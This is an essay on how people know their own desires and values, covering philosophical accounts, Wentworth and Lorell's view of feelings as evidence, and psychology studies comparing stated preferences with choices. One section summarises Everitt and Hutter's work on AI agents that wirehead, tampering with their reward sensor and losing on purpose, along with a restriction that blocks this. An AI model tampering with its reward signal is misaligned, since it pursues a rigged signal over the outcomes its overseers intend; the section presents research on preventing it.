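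This gives the right answer about the sofa, whatever the details of the case, but the method is reliable only if wanting something makes it look attractive. The mind must therefore contain a special link between desires and appearances, whereas Byrne's rule had seemed to need only ordinary reasoning. Ashwell's earlier conference paper, *Knowing Our Desires*, also raises two doubts about the proposal. First, attractive appearances may go with liking rather than wanting, so a person who liked something but had no motivation to pursue it could still find it attractive. Second, if cake looked desirable in the way that it looks brown, we would expect small children to assume that everybody wants it. But they understand at about two and a half that people want different things, before they understand that people can hold different beliefs. The paper concludes that to know our desires we must "keep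 one eye on ourselves" as well as on the object.

### Katherine's evidence

In Lawlor's example, Katherine tries to find out whether she wants a second child mainly by observing herself. She could list the merits of having one and still not know whether she wants to, so she begins to notice what she imagines and feels. Some of this comes unprompted, such as the memory of a newborn as she puts away her son's outgrown clothes. Later she asks herself why she keeps thinking about this. She deliberately replays the scenes and fills in details, including the crying and the night feeds, and finds that she likes to linger over them.

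Lawlor calls the next step causal self-interpretation. Katherine asks what makes her keep returning to these images, and infers that the most likely cause is a desire for another child. She does not ask whether the images or the desire would be reasonable. She also has to interpret several things together. If she decides that the pang at her friend's pregnancy was not envy, she has less reason to think that she wants another child.

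The same images can have another cause. Katherine may notice that every child she imagines is exactly like the son she already has, and that she fantasizes about freezing him at his present age. She may then conclude that she wants to have him all over again and does not want a second child. More memories of holding him as a baby would not help her decide between these explanations, because she would expect them either way. A daydream about a child quite unlike him would be more informative.

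Katherine's first conclusion is usually provisional. She says to herself, "I think I want another," and waits to see whether she resists the thought. She may find herself answering that this isn't it. If she doesn't resist it, she can try living with it for a while, for example by not giving the baby clothes to charity yet. Lawlor describes two signs that Katherine has identified a real desire. The first is that the desire explains why her mind has been so full of these scenes. The second is that the scenes change once she has acknowledged it. She starts to feel hope or anticipation, and she asks "how might we?" instead of "do I want this?"

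In the best case Katherine also feels at ease with her answer, but Lawlor denies that this proves her right. Some people are so uncomfortable not knowing what they want that they cling to the first answer they find and try to live by it, and they would feel settled whether or not it was true. Others never feel certain, because they can always think of a more complicated desire that would explain the same feelings. Trying out a provisional answer means living with it for a time, so being able to live with it doesn't show that it is correct. The trial could also change what Katherine wants. If a year of acting as if she wanted a second child made her want one, her answer would be true at the end of the year but might have been false at the start.

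Katherine could also give up and say that she doesn't know. Lawlor thinks people seldom settle for that answer. If years pass without a second child, she will feel pressure to adopt a description that fits what happened, such as "I wanted it, but not enough". By then she is partly explaining why she didn't act, and her evidence about the original desire is old.

The method assumes that desires cause such images. Lawlor speculates that, because a mind has many needs and limited attention, a desire is more likely to be acted on if it produces a vivid, coherent scene. That would explain why an image can seem like a message even though no one sent it. Lawlor leaves open whether this causal account is true, but the inference depends on something like it. If Katherine's images came only from a week of sorting baby clothes, they would be weak evidence of what she wants.

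Cassam's essay in The Philosophers' Magazine extends the account to small wants. A diner who orders a gin and tonic may picture the drink, or remember enjoying one last night, and infer from the effect on him that he wants one, too quickly to notice the inference. Cassam thinks this explains how the diner can be wrong, since people can misinterpret almost any evidence. An inference would explain the error, but the error doesn't prove that he made one, since people can also be wrong without inferring anything, as when a man mistakes a stranger for his brother at a glance. Lawlor is more cautious about easy cases. She finds it plausible that someone with flu simply knows that she wants to feel better, and argues only that inference is one of several ordinary ways to find out what one wants. Someone can also discover a want when unexpected news disappoints her, or when she proposes a trip to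 the beach and notices that the idea doesn't appeal to her.

If Ruth tries several of these routes on the offer of the cabin, they may give her different answers. The details below are invented.

| What Ruth starts from | The step she takes | Her answer | How it could be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cabin is quiet, cheap and good for her | She wants what is desirable | "I want to go" | She approves of solitude without wanting it |
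| The cabin looks bleak when she pictures it | She wants what looks inviting | "I don't want to go" | She is tired, and everything looks bleak tonight |
| She daydreams about silence, always at her desk | The likeliest cause is a desire for fewer interruptions | "I want a quieter office" | A colleague's holiday photographs set off the daydreams |
| She has left the invitation unanswered for ten days | The same explanation would fit anyone who did this | "I don't want to go" | She has been busy |

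All but the last of these routes give Ruth peculiar access. But the answers conflict, so at least one of them is wrong about the cabin or beside the point, and nothing in the answers themselves shows which one is privileged. The daydreams seem the most useful evidence because, unlike the merits of the cabin, they distinguish a love of solitude from a dislike of interruptions.

### Discovering a want or making up one's mind

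Ruth can use any of these routes only if she already wants something and has to find out what it is. Lawlor sets her own account against three philosophers who think that people ordinarily know their desires without having to discover them. All three accept that people sometimes learn of a desire from their behaviour or from a therapist, but they treat this as the exception.

Charles Taylor holds that people partly create their emotions by interpreting them. Desires are bound up with feelings, as the wish to hide is bound up with shame, so the words a person finds for a feeling help to shape her desires too. On this view, when Katherine says that she longs for another child, she helps to make it true. Someone who later says, as she does, that she only wanted her son to stay small would often be describing a new desire, shaped by the new description, and would not have been wrong before. Taylor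 does not think that people can change what they feel just by renaming it. They have to come to "see-feel" that a description is right. Katherine could therefore still be wrong, since she might adopt a description that never really fits. But then something about her feelings must already favour one description over another before she finds it, and she can be right or wrong about that.

Sydney Shoemaker thinks that a rational person who understands what desire is needs no evidence about herself to know what she wants. She will say yes to "Do you want X?" if she would say yes to "Shall I give you X?" If she seems not to know what she wants, then either she is not being fully rational or she doesn't yet have the desire. Lawlor replies that Katherine could not answer "Shall I give you another child?" without going through the same images and reactions as before, so she would still have to infer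 what she wants. In an earlier paper, Shoemaker himself doubted whether any test question would do for desires what "Is it true?" does for beliefs.

His question works better for Ruth's first fortnight. If anyone had offered her two weeks alone, she would have said yes at once. By this test, she wanted the fortnight and knew that she did, but was wrong about how she would respond to it. That describes the booking fairly, but it leaves out her belief that she values solitude, because nobody can offer her solitude in general and see whether she accepts.

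Richard Moran's view has been the most influential. He holds that someone who wonders whether she fears unemployment normally asks whether unemployment is something to fear, and makes up her mind by answering. Katherine would ask whether a second child is worth wanting. If she sees reasons to want one, she forms or endorses the desire, and so knows that she has it. If she doesn't know what she wants, it is usually because she hasn't made up her mind. Moran accepts that she may also have a desire she cannot endorse, such as a wish for revenge that her therapist points out. She can know about that desire only as she might know about another person's, and Moran calls her estranged from it.

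Moran argues that evidence alone may not be enough. A woman who concluded from her daydreams that she probably wanted a child, and took no further interest in the matter, would be strangely detached from her own life. Lawlor replies that knowing what one wants and knowing what to want are different kinds of self-knowledge. Katherine can ask whether she wants a child without considering whether she can afford one or whether it fits her other plans. She can also ask whether the idea keeps occurring to her because of social pressure, and she can conclude that she wants a child but should not have one. Cassam also complains that theories like Moran's suit an imaginary species he calls *homo philosophicus*, whose desires always follow its reasons.

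Ashwell doubts that people are estranged from all the desires they don't endorse. She sometimes wants to watch another episode of a generic crime drama when she should be working. She sees no value in watching it, but the desire doesn't feel like someone else's, and she feels guilty because it is hers. She also thinks Moran cannot explain how she knows, when the alarm rings, that she doesn't want to get up even though she judges that she should.

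Webber (2016), in *Knowing One's Own Desires*, argues that deciding what is worth wanting cannot be the basic way people find out what they want, whether "worth wanting" means good or attractive to the person. If it means good, deciding that something is good often leaves a person's desires unchanged, so it cannot be a dependable way to know them. Moran himself granted in 2004 that someone may want to do a thing because it is disgusting and still acknowledge the desire as his own. If it means attractive to the person, she has to know some of her desires before she can decide. For example, someone deciding whether he wants to change jobs needs to know how much he minds the commute.

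People cannot reliably find out what they want by watching their own behaviour. In a Jean-Paul Sartre novel that Webber discusses, Daniel resents his reputation for being sentimental and decides to disprove it by drowning his cats in the Seine, but at the water's edge he cannot do it. He knew how he had always treated the cats, but he had misread the evidence. Webber thinks Daniel should have attended to how the cats appealed to him, as a person can attend to the way an alarm clock seems to demand that he get up. This is close to Ashwell's proposal. It also suggests how Byrne could answer the dilemma, since the man with the commute can consider how arduous the journey seems without first identifying his desires.

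Lawlor's case against the other three is strongest when the evidence predates the question. Katherine had felt wistful about her son's growing up for months before the words "have another" came to her, and a decision she had not yet made cannot explain those feelings. Lawlor's case is weaker where it relies on Katherine's sense that there is a fact for her to discover, because by Lawlor's own standard such a feeling proves little. A defender of Shoemaker could say that Katherine was still forming the desire, and would often be right about small matters. Byrne, for example, says he had no desire to go to an Indian restaurant until his companion asked, and acquired one by thinking about dinner.

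How long a desire lasts may matter as well. Peterson (2017), in *A Puzzle about Desire*, starts from the common view that to want something is to have a disposition, for instance to act to get it in suitable circumstances. But people seem to learn how they would act largely from how they have acted before, and others can use that evidence too. So it is hard to see how anyone could have privileged access to a desire, by which Peterson means knowledge that is both highly secure and available only to the person herself. Yet a man stranded in the Nevada desert without water surely has such knowledge of his thirst. Peterson concludes that some desires are not dispositions, and that people know them through a felt attraction. He still denies that anyone has privileged access to a dispositional attitude. If a love of solitude is a dispositional attitude, Ruth may know very securely that an empty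 house attracts her tonight, but much less securely that she values being alone.

More recent writers have not settled on a single method. Shimamura (2021), in *The Transparency of Desire as Motivation*, argues that Moran, Byrne and Ashwell each fail either to explain a person's authority about her desires or to keep her attention on the world. In a later master's thesis, Cortés Bau rejects three outward-looking accounts, including Byrne's, but thinks the method can work for some desires if we distinguish active from passive self-knowledge. A distinction like this fits Ruth's situation. She can make up her mind about the week in April and will then know what she has decided, but she can only try to explain what drove her to the bakery queue on the third morning, because that has already happened.

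## Feelings as evidence about one's own values

Ruth took her restlessness in the silent cabin as a reason to doubt that she loves solitude. If her values were simply her feelings, she would have had nothing to doubt, because she would have stopped valuing solitude on the third evening and started again when she cheered up. If feelings only trained her, as a burn trains a toddler to avoid the stove, the bad evening would make her less likely to book another cabin, but she couldn't conclude anything about herself from it.

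In *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, John Wentworth and David Lorell reject both views. They propose that reward signals such as enjoyment and disgust are evidence a person uses to update her beliefs about her values, much as she updates her beliefs about the weather when she sees clouds. Lawlor's Katherine reasons in a similar way when she asks what is causing her daydreams. If feelings are ordinary evidence, someone who finds another explanation for a feeling should give it less weight as evidence of her values.

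### A plate of ant larvae

Wentworth and Lorell's example is escamoles, a Mexican dish of ant larvae. A man eats them for the first time, enjoys the taste, and comes to believe that they are good. Then someone tells him what they are. He pictures himself eating squirming larvae, feels disgusted, and lowers his estimate of how good they are. Someone else tells him that escamoles are very healthy. He feels nothing in particular, but he already believes that he values health, so he raises his estimate to the extent that he trusts the speaker.

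Later he thinks about it. He knows that the idea of eating an insect disgusts him automatically, so the disgust is weaker evidence about his values than it seemed, and he partly reverses the reduction. He may still feel some disgust the next time he sees the dish, and eat it anyway.

The remark about health shows that a fact can change someone's estimate of his values without any feeling. But the new estimate is only as reliable as the older belief it depends on. The diner, like Ashwell with her flossing, may have learned only that escamoles are good for him.

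Lorell explains the last step with the example of a wet pavement. Either rain or a sprinkler that comes on at random can wet it. Someone who sees the wet pavement has some reason to think that it rained. If she then learns that the sprinkler was on, rain becomes less likely again, though both may have happened. This fall in support for one cause of an observation when another sufficient cause is found is called explaining away. The diner's automatic aversion corresponds to the sprinkler, and his values to the rain.

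Some invented figures show how large the effect can be. Setting aside the remark about health, suppose that before feeling any disgust the diner thought there was a 30 per cent chance that his values were against escamoles. Suppose also that the thought of eating larvae has a 90 per cent chance of disgusting him if they are, and a 10 per cent chance if they aren't. Of a thousand diners like him, 300 have values against the food, and 270 of those feel disgust. Of the other 700, 70 do. So 270 of the 340 disgusted diners have values against the food, and his estimate should rise from 30 to about 79 per cent.

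Now suppose all thousand diners also have an automatic aversion to insects, which on its own produces disgust with probability 0.8 whatever they value. A diner then avoids disgust only if neither cause produces it. Diners whose values are against the food avoid it with probability 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.02, so 294 of the 300 feel disgust. The rest avoid it with probability 0.9 × 0.2, or 0.18, so 574 of the 700 feel disgust. Now only 294 of the 868 disgusted diners, about 34 per cent, have values against the food.

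| What the diner knows about his aversion to insects | Chance of disgust if his values are against the food | Chance of disgust if they are not | Chance, given disgust, that his values are against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| He has none | 0.90 | 0.10 | 79% |
| He has an even chance of having one | 0.94 | 0.46 | 47% |
| He certainly has one | 0.98 | 0.82 | 34% |
| He has one that always produces disgust | 1.00 | 1.00 | 30% |

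Even in the last row, the figure only returns to the 30 per cent he started with. Explaining away a feeling can cancel the evidence it provided, but it can't provide evidence for the opposite conclusion. Ruth might fairly blame the damp for her low spirits in her first cabin, if damp would have depressed her anyway. She should then be only as confident that she loves solitude as she was before the trip.

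The diner also needs some reason to believe he has the aversion. If he only suspects it, his estimate should be 47 per cent, and he can improve it by checking how he reacts to insects he has no other opinion about. The calculation also assumes that the aversion and his values are independent. If a lifelong aversion tends to turn into a considered objection to eating insects, learning that he has the aversion is some evidence that his values are against the food, so the figure should fall by less.

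### Learning values from reward

Before Wentworth and Lorell made their proposal, *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) had already presented a formal version of the idea for artificial agents that learn from reward. An agent built to maximise its reward signal has an incentive to wirehead, meaning to tamper with that signal. For example, a simple chess program that receives 1 for a win and −1 for a loss will try to win, but a sufficiently intelligent one might realise that it could alter its own sensor to always report 1. Everitt and Hutter compare this with Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give you the most pleasant delusions but make you useless to the real world. An agent would enter the machine if it cared only about reward, but not if it cared about the state of the world.

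In their alternative, value reinforcement learning, the agent uses reward to find out what is worth pursuing. It starts with a prior over utility functions, each of which assigns a number to every state of the world according to how good that state is. One of these functions is the true one, but the agent doesn't know which. When it reaches a state s and receives a reward r, it updates its beliefs with Bayes' rule:

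C(u | s, r) = C(u) × [u(s) = r] ÷ C(r | s)

Here C(u) is the prior probability that u is the true function. The bracket equals 1 if u gives state s the value r, and 0 if it doesn't. C(r | s) is the combined prior probability of all the functions that give s that value. If the agent reaches a position and receives a reward of 1, it can eliminate every function that gives the position a different value. This evidence is much less ambiguous than the diner's, since a reward either fits a utility function exactly or rules it out.

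Learning in this way doesn't remove the incentive to tamper. Once the agent has received r, every function it still considers possible gives the state a value of exactly r. Everitt and Hutter prove that if the agent chooses actions by how good it expects the results to look after it has updated, it behaves just like an ordinary reward maximiser.

In one example, an agent can either reach a neutral position or lose a game. It considers two possible utility functions, which both value the neutral position at 0. The true one, which the agent thinks is two-thirds likely, values losing at −1, and the other values it at 1. If the agent loses and rigs its sensor to report 1, it will treat that reading as evidence that rules out the true function. The remaining function values the loss at 1, which is better than the 0 for the neutral position, so the agent loses on purpose.

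Everitt and Hutter's solution is to restrict which actions the agent may take. For each state an action might lead to, the agent compares the probability of observing each reward with the probability, on its current beliefs, that the state is really worth that much. It may take the action only if the two match in every case. With the sensor fixed, the agent is certain to observe a 1, but it thinks there is only a one-third chance that losing is worth 1, so it may not fix the sensor. It then has to judge losing by its current beliefs, which give an expected value of 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so it prefers the neutral position.

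If an action passes this test, the agent's expected belief after receiving the reward equals its belief beforehand. It can still learn from the reward it actually gets. Everitt and Hutter compare this with checking whether there is milk in the fridge. Deciding to look shouldn't change your belief about the milk, but seeing it should. Tampering is like holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes as you open the door. In a small simulation with twenty states, an ordinary reward maximiser always chose a state with a falsely high reading. Under most settings, an agent restricted to actions that pass the test could choose only states in which its sensor was accurate.

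Ruth could apply a similar test to herself. If she packs sedatives for her next trip, she knows that she will feel serene whether or not she values solitude, so the serenity should not change her estimate.

Wentworth and Lorell suggest that people can avoid wireheading because they have beliefs about their values and learn about them from reward. Everitt and Hutter show that this isn't enough, because their unrestricted agent also learns about its values from reward and still tampers with the reward signal. Something must also stop people from choosing evidence because it will support a pleasant conclusion, though they sometimes do this anyway.

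The restricted agent also lacks the diner's ability to explain a feeling away. It assumes its rewards are accurate and relies on the restriction to keep them accurate. Everitt and Hutter also consider an agent that knows how a given state would distort its reward, which is roughly what the diner knows about insects. They think such an agent would probably avoid the problem directly, but they fear that in most cases the distortions would be too hard to specify. People have learned some of the common distortions from experience but probably miss many others.

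The formal model covers only one action followed by one reward, and it assumes an outside judge who knows the true utility function and gives rewards according to it. Ruth has no such judge, so we still need to explain what her feelings are evidence of. For example, if her values are whatever most compactly describes her rewards, each new feeling is one more observation of the pattern being described.

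### The pleasure of imagining something

The diner's disgust was a response to a picture in his head, which suggests that people could investigate their values just by imagining things. Wentworth (2025) recommends this in *Human Values ≠ Goodness*. He claims that the "yumminess" someone feels when imagining a thing measures how much they value it. By this he means yearning, as though having the thing would make them more complete. He feels it when he imagines a mathematical theory of how minds work inside or a great night of dancing, and feels it less strongly when he imagines being alone on his balcony at night, watching the city.

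He contrasts values with goodness, by which he means whatever people tell each other they should value. By his test, Ruth's admiration for hermits is no evidence of what she values unless she also feels drawn to the empty cabin when she pictures it.

However, the feeling can't be a direct reading of her values. Wentworth says in a footnote that imagining the theory of minds first gives him a mild "ugh", because he has tried to build one and failed. He feels the pleasure only when he sets that aside and pictures the finished theory. He explains away the "ugh" by its cause, as the diner did with his disgust. In the essay he sums up values as "roughly" the yumminess, but he told a commenter that values are, loosely speaking, the things in the world that trigger the feelings and definitely not the feelings.

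Other commenters described things they value without any such feeling. One believes in helping sick friends but finds it mostly annoying to think about buying groceries for one and driving them over. Another cares a great deal about having a room to sleep in but feels almost nothing when he thinks about it. A third observed that a new relationship feels much yummier than the same relationship ten years later, though it may be far more valuable by then.

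The claim can still hold in some of these cases if we change what the person imagines. The reluctant shopper might feel more when picturing the friend fed and recovering, and the man with the room might feel dread at losing it. Another commenter pointed out that fear and disgust also signal what people value. But we then have to choose which imagined scene counts, and people also misjudge how events will feel when they happen. Yumminess is therefore a useful clue to a person's values, but it needs interpretation and measures them poorly.

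The causes of the feeling also matter. Byrnes described a twelve-year-old girl who loves a style of dress that she copied from celebrities and older teenagers. Wentworth replied that the style is part of her values if it excites her in its own right, wherever she got it from. If her feelings about it are mostly social anxiety or a longing to be liked, the style isn't part of her values, though being liked might be. She can't tell which is true just from how strongly she feels. She would have to work out what causes the feeling, perhaps by asking whether she would still want to wear the clothes on a day when nobody would see her.

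### A sadist who rejects cruelty

A reader of Wentworth and Lorell's original proposal raised the case of a sadist who feels good each time he hurts somebody but doesn't endorse hurting people and avoids it. The reader's intuition was that the sadist's desire not to hurt people reflects what he values.

Lorell answered that the sadist can treat his pleasure the way the diner treated his disgust. The pleasure could come from a built-in sadistic response or from valuing other people's pain. Once he is sure he has the built-in response, he can lower the probability that he values hurting people.

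This answer is right, but it can only return the sadist to what he would have believed without the pleasure. To conclude that he cares about not hurting people, he needs other evidence, such as distress when he remembers hurting someone or delight in someone else's happiness. The two causes of his response are also harder to separate than the diner's. The diner can test his aversion without any escamoles because it covers insects of every kind, whereas the sadist is responding to cruelty itself, whose value to him is in doubt.

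Lorell's account of values faces a further problem. If a person's values are the simplest consistent pattern in his rewards, then a steady pleasure in cruelty looks like part of the pattern, whether or not it is built in. Lorell could reply that the pattern has to cover everything the sadist feels. If he is warm towards people on most days and miserable for weeks after hurting one, "cares about people, with one nasty reflex" may describe him better than "values cruelty". That reply seems plausible for this sadist. It wouldn't work for one who enjoyed cruelty and felt nothing else about it, but he would presumably have no feelings that could lead him to reject it either.

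Wentworth's later claim leads to a harsher conclusion. A commenter asked about a sadist who gets great pleasure from torturing animals, although everyone has taught him that it is wrong. The commenter asked whether the claim implies that the sadist should obey this rule only as far as doing so lets him torture more animals in the long run. Wentworth replied that the man may have practical reasons to stop, such as keeping friends who hate what he does. But Wentworth also accepted that if nearly all humans enjoyed torturing animals, they should do it by their own values.

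For the sadist who rejects cruelty, the result of the yumminess test therefore depends on how his rejection feels. If he longs to be gentle, he values gentleness as well as cruelty. If he has reasoned his way to the view that cruelty is wrong, but the thought of living by that view doesn't feel good, then by this test he values only cruelty, which is a strange result for a man who never hurts anyone. Part of the disagreement is over words, since Byrnes thinks that what Wentworth calls values are closer to what most people call desires. But even if we say only that the man desires to be cruel, the test leaves out his view that cruelty is wrong, which governs how he behaves.

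### The drug rush

Some feelings seem not to be evidence about values. *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* compares a person's reward signals to a screen on which her values appear, and screens can break. If the left half of a television picture turns solid blue, a viewer assumes that the set has failed, not that the object on the screen has become half blue, because sets often fail that way. Likewise, someone who feels a drug rush should think that the drug is interfering with his reward signals, not that his values have suddenly become very strange.

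Byrnes objects here too, because he thinks people disown feelings when they dislike the idea of acting on them. Some people who take a drug say they like it and it's awesome, while others say it hacks their reward system and gives them an urge. If the second group merely dislike the idea of pursuing the drug, perhaps for social reasons, then calling the signal unreliable expresses their disapproval of the urge rather than any fault they have found in the signal. In *The Active Self*, an essay from his series on how people picture their own minds, Byrnes adds that the same brain produces both the desires people see as their own and the urges they disown.

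Experimental evidence suggests that people's approval of a motivation affects whether they count it as a value, at least in someone else. *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* (Newman, De Freitas and Knobe, 2014) describes a study that Joshua Knobe and Erica Roedder published in 2009. Some participants read about Jim, who believes in racial equality but sometimes feels a pull towards discrimination, acts on it, and wishes that he didn't. Others read about a Jim who believes in advancing his own race and feels an unwelcome pull towards equality. Participants tended to say that the first Jim did not value discrimination and that the second did value equality. Both men rejected their pull in the same way, so the difference seems to come from whether participants approved of it.

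Using the same stories and others like them, Newman and colleagues ran five experiments and found that people tend to believe in a "true self" that draws everyone towards what is morally good. This belief affected what they thought a person valued. In an earlier study, liberal participants tended to count a man's acceptance of homosexuality, but not his condemnation of it, as part of his true self, while conservatives did the reverse. The participants were judging invented characters, so the results don't show that people sort their own feelings the same way, but they do make Byrnes's suspicion more credible.

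A commenter on Wentworth's 2025 essay described two men. One is addicted to heroin and hates his craving. The other is gay, lives among people who condemn homosexuality, and hates his attraction to men. Both get the strongest yumminess from the thing they reject, and both face social disapproval. The commenter thinks the addict is right about what he wants to want and the gay man is mistaken, and challenged Wentworth to explain the difference. Many readers will agree with the commenter, but Newman and colleagues' evidence suggests this might be partly because they disapprove of heroin and not of homosexuality.

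Wentworth and Lorell answer Byrnes that someone can value a thing and separately value or dislike being a person who pursues it. This fits both kinds of drug user. But they treat the feeling about the drug and the feeling about being a user as evidence in the same way, so their answer provides no reason to call the rush unreliable.

A better reply would start from Byrnes's own example in *The Active Self*. A white shirt looks red under a red torch, but its owner still knows it is white because the torch explains the colour. She can check by switching the torch off, whether or not she likes red. People can often check a drug's effects in the same way. If a man feels blissful after a dose at a party, at a bus stop and in a dentist's waiting room, he has good evidence that the drug causes the bliss, so he shouldn't conclude from feeling blissful at the bus stop that he loves being there. He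 can see this without disapproving of the drug.

The same check is less useful for finding out whether he values the drug itself. He can't dismiss the pleasure as evidence just because the drug causes it, since chocolate causes pleasure too. He could look at his other feelings, such as dread the next morning or relief during a month without the drug, but he might have no regrets. Byrnes seems to be right on this narrower question.

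Addiction is a harder case. A single rush looks like an error in the evidence that feelings give about a person's values, but a craving that has lasted ten years is a stable part of that evidence. Wentworth accepted this in the discussion of his 2025 essay, where he said that drugs like heroin already let people overwrite their values. On his view, a person has good reason to avoid heroin while he still has his present values, but may have no such reason once they have changed. An addict who longs to be free of the drug still has some of his earlier values.

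### From "I value it" to "I ought to"

Wentworth and Lorell's original puzzle concerned the is-ought gap, the difficulty of inferring how things ought to be from how they are. An agent could in principle pursue almost any goal in the same world, so it is unclear how its observations could teach it about its values. They answer that reward bridges the gap by giving the agent evidence about its values.

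Treating feelings as evidence explains how someone can learn what she values, much as she learns about her blood pressure. "Ruth values solitude" is a statement about how Ruth is. When she doubts it because she felt restless, she reasons from one fact about herself to another, and doesn't have to derive an "ought" from an "is".

Whether she ought to value solitude, or ought to act on it if she does, is a different question. A commenter on Wentworth's essay objected that it gives no reason to act on feelings of yumminess rather than on principles, commitments, or other people's advice and arguments. He cited the philosopher G. E. Moore's open-question argument that, however fully we describe what someone feels or wants, it still makes sense to ask whether it is good. Wentworth's claim about what the animal torturers should do "according to their own values" is a claim about what would satisfy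 them.

The premise that people ought to pursue whatever they value could supply the missing step, but it is a moral premise, and no amount of pleasure or disgust is evidence for it. If the sadist became certain that he valued cruelty, he would know something important about himself, but he would still have the best reason not to be cruel, which is that cruelty hurts people.

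## How well reported preferences match choices

Researchers can observe which cabins Ruth books, even though only she can feel her restlessness on the third evening. If she says that quiet matters more to her than price, they can offer her a long series of cabins, some quiet and expensive, others noisy and cheap, and check whether her choices match what she said. Psychologists use the term attribute weight for how much one feature of an option counts in a person's choices. For more than fifty years, they have asked people to state their weights and compared the answers with what those people chose.

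### Guessing at one's own reasons

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), the best-known statement of the sceptical view, argues that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments and choices. When asked why they chose something, they rely on a theory about what usually causes such choices, often one they have picked up from their culture. Their explanation is sometimes correct, because the theory is sometimes correct. On this view, a man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there has only considered why people usually enjoy parties, and perhaps checked that he didn't dislike the people at this one.

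In their most famous study, 52 shoppers looked at four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but none mentioned position as a reason, and almost all denied it when asked. People also credited things that had not influenced them. Students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Of those whose copy described the baby's messy crib, 86 per cent said the description had made the scene more moving, but students whose copy left it out were just as moved.

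These people were wrong about what had caused their reaction, which is different from being wrong about the reaction itself. A shopper could know that she liked the right-hand pair best without knowing why. Nisbett and Wilson themselves accept that people know more about their own emotions, evaluations and plans than observers do. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the stocking study is poor evidence even about how people decide, because sceptics have confused the causes of a decision process with the process itself.

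But a claim about an attribute weight is a claim about what causes a choice. If Ruth says that quiet matters more to her than price, she is saying what leads her to choose one cabin over another, so the sceptics' thesis does apply to her.

Nisbett's study with Nancy Bellows bears most directly on such claims. Women read the file of an applicant for a job as a crisis counsellor. The researchers varied five facts: whether the applicant was attractive, whether she had superb academic credentials, whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, whether she had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers rated her on four qualities and then said how each fact had influenced each rating. Other participants, the observers, predicted how such facts would influence their own judgments without seeing the file.

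The researchers correlated the answers with the real effects. A correlation of 1 means two sets of numbers rise and fall together perfectly, 0 means they are unrelated, and a negative figure means one tends to fall as the other rises. The readers' reports correlated 0.94 with the real effects for ratings of intelligence, but −0.31 for liking, 0.14 for sympathy and 0.11 for flexibility. The observers did about as well on intelligence and about as badly on the rest. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups were consulting the same common theories. They proposed that a report should count as evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess.

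That is a reasonable standard, but their study applied it to averages. Suppose the spilled coffee made half the readers like the applicant more and the other half like her less, and every reader correctly reported how it had affected them. The average effect and the average report would both be zero, so an observer who guessed "no effect" would look as well informed as the readers. Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, object on other grounds, arguing that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed earlier research selectively, that participants may have been responding to hints about what the experimenters expected, and that the comparison with observers confounds the test. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that they chose most of their situations because they expected people to get them wrong, and that they were no better than their participants at predicting what would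 have an effect.

### A mistaken assumption about method

Nisbett and Wilson knew of one body of research that gave more support to self-knowledge. Researchers had asked clinical psychologists to diagnose patients from test scores, or stockbrokers to assess shares. They calculated how much each indicator had counted in these judgments and compared the results with how much the experts said it had counted. Slovic and Lichtenstein's 1971 review of this work found serious discrepancies. Nisbett and Wilson were more impressed that almost every study had found some agreement, but they attributed it to training. A stockbroker learns how he is supposed to weigh a company's earnings, and he could state the rule before assessing any shares. Nisbett and Wilson suspected that his description of how another stockbroker weighs the indicators might predict his own judgments just as well as his description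 of himself.

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, point out that the studies of the 1970s and 1980s assumed everyone chooses by giving each attribute a weight, multiplying it by how well the option does on that attribute, and adding up the results. Many people take shortcuts instead, and a researcher who ignores this can mistake an accurate report for an inaccurate one.

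Suppose Ruth compares two cabins on quiet, view and price, and picks the one that is better on more of them. Measured as a share of the full range on offer, cabin A is better by 0.1 on quiet and by 0.1 on view, but worse by 0.8 on price. A wins two to one, so she takes it, and she truthfully says that the three features counted equally. A researcher who assumes that she weighed the size of each difference will calculate that, with equal weights, she should have taken B. To explain her choice, he has to conclude that quiet and view together count more than eight times as much as price. He will then wrongly report that Ruth doesn't know her own weights, because he misunderstood her method.

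### A hundred choices, nine attributes

Morris and colleagues therefore estimated each person's method as well as her weights. In three of their five studies, 723 people in the United States each made 100 choices between two options that differed on nine attributes. Two of these studies used imaginary rental homes, which varied in attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Everybody saw the same pairs of homes in one study, and each person saw a new set in the other. The third study used real films, with ratings for qualities such as plot, dialogue and cinematography, and participants had to watch the trailer of a film they had chosen. The remaining two studies added 421 observers, for a total of 1,144 people.

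Participants were told to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to describe it later. Afterwards, they rated how much they had cared about each attribute and said whether they had used any of three shortcuts. These were deciding by a single attribute, treating all the attributes that matter as equally important, and noticing only which option is better on an attribute, not by how much, as Ruth did with the cabins. Some of these shortcuts can be combined, which makes six possible methods, including the full weighing that earlier researchers had assumed.

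The researchers then calculated which method and weights best accounted for each person's choices. A flexible method can fit almost any set of choices, so the calculation penalised flexibility. They also tested the calculation on simulated choosers whose methods and weights they already knew, and it correctly identified the shortcuts for more than 80 per cent of them. Among the real participants, only 40 per cent had weighed everything in the way the early researchers had assumed.

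| | Homes, same pairs for everyone | Homes, new pairs for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between reported and fitted weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| The same, without people who used one attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Observers' average correlation | about 0.63 | not tested | about 0.32 |
| People who named their whole method correctly | 35% | 36% | 47% |

A correlation can be high even when someone reports the wrong amounts, as long as the pattern is right. If Ruth's choices implied weights of 0.9 for quiet, 0.3 for price and 0 for view, and she reported 0.6, 0.2 and 0, the correlation would be a perfect 1 even though two of her figures were too low. So Morris and colleagues also measured the average gap between reported and fitted weights, on a scale from −1 to 1. It was 0.13 and 0.12 for homes and 0.21 for films, so people had the amounts roughly right.

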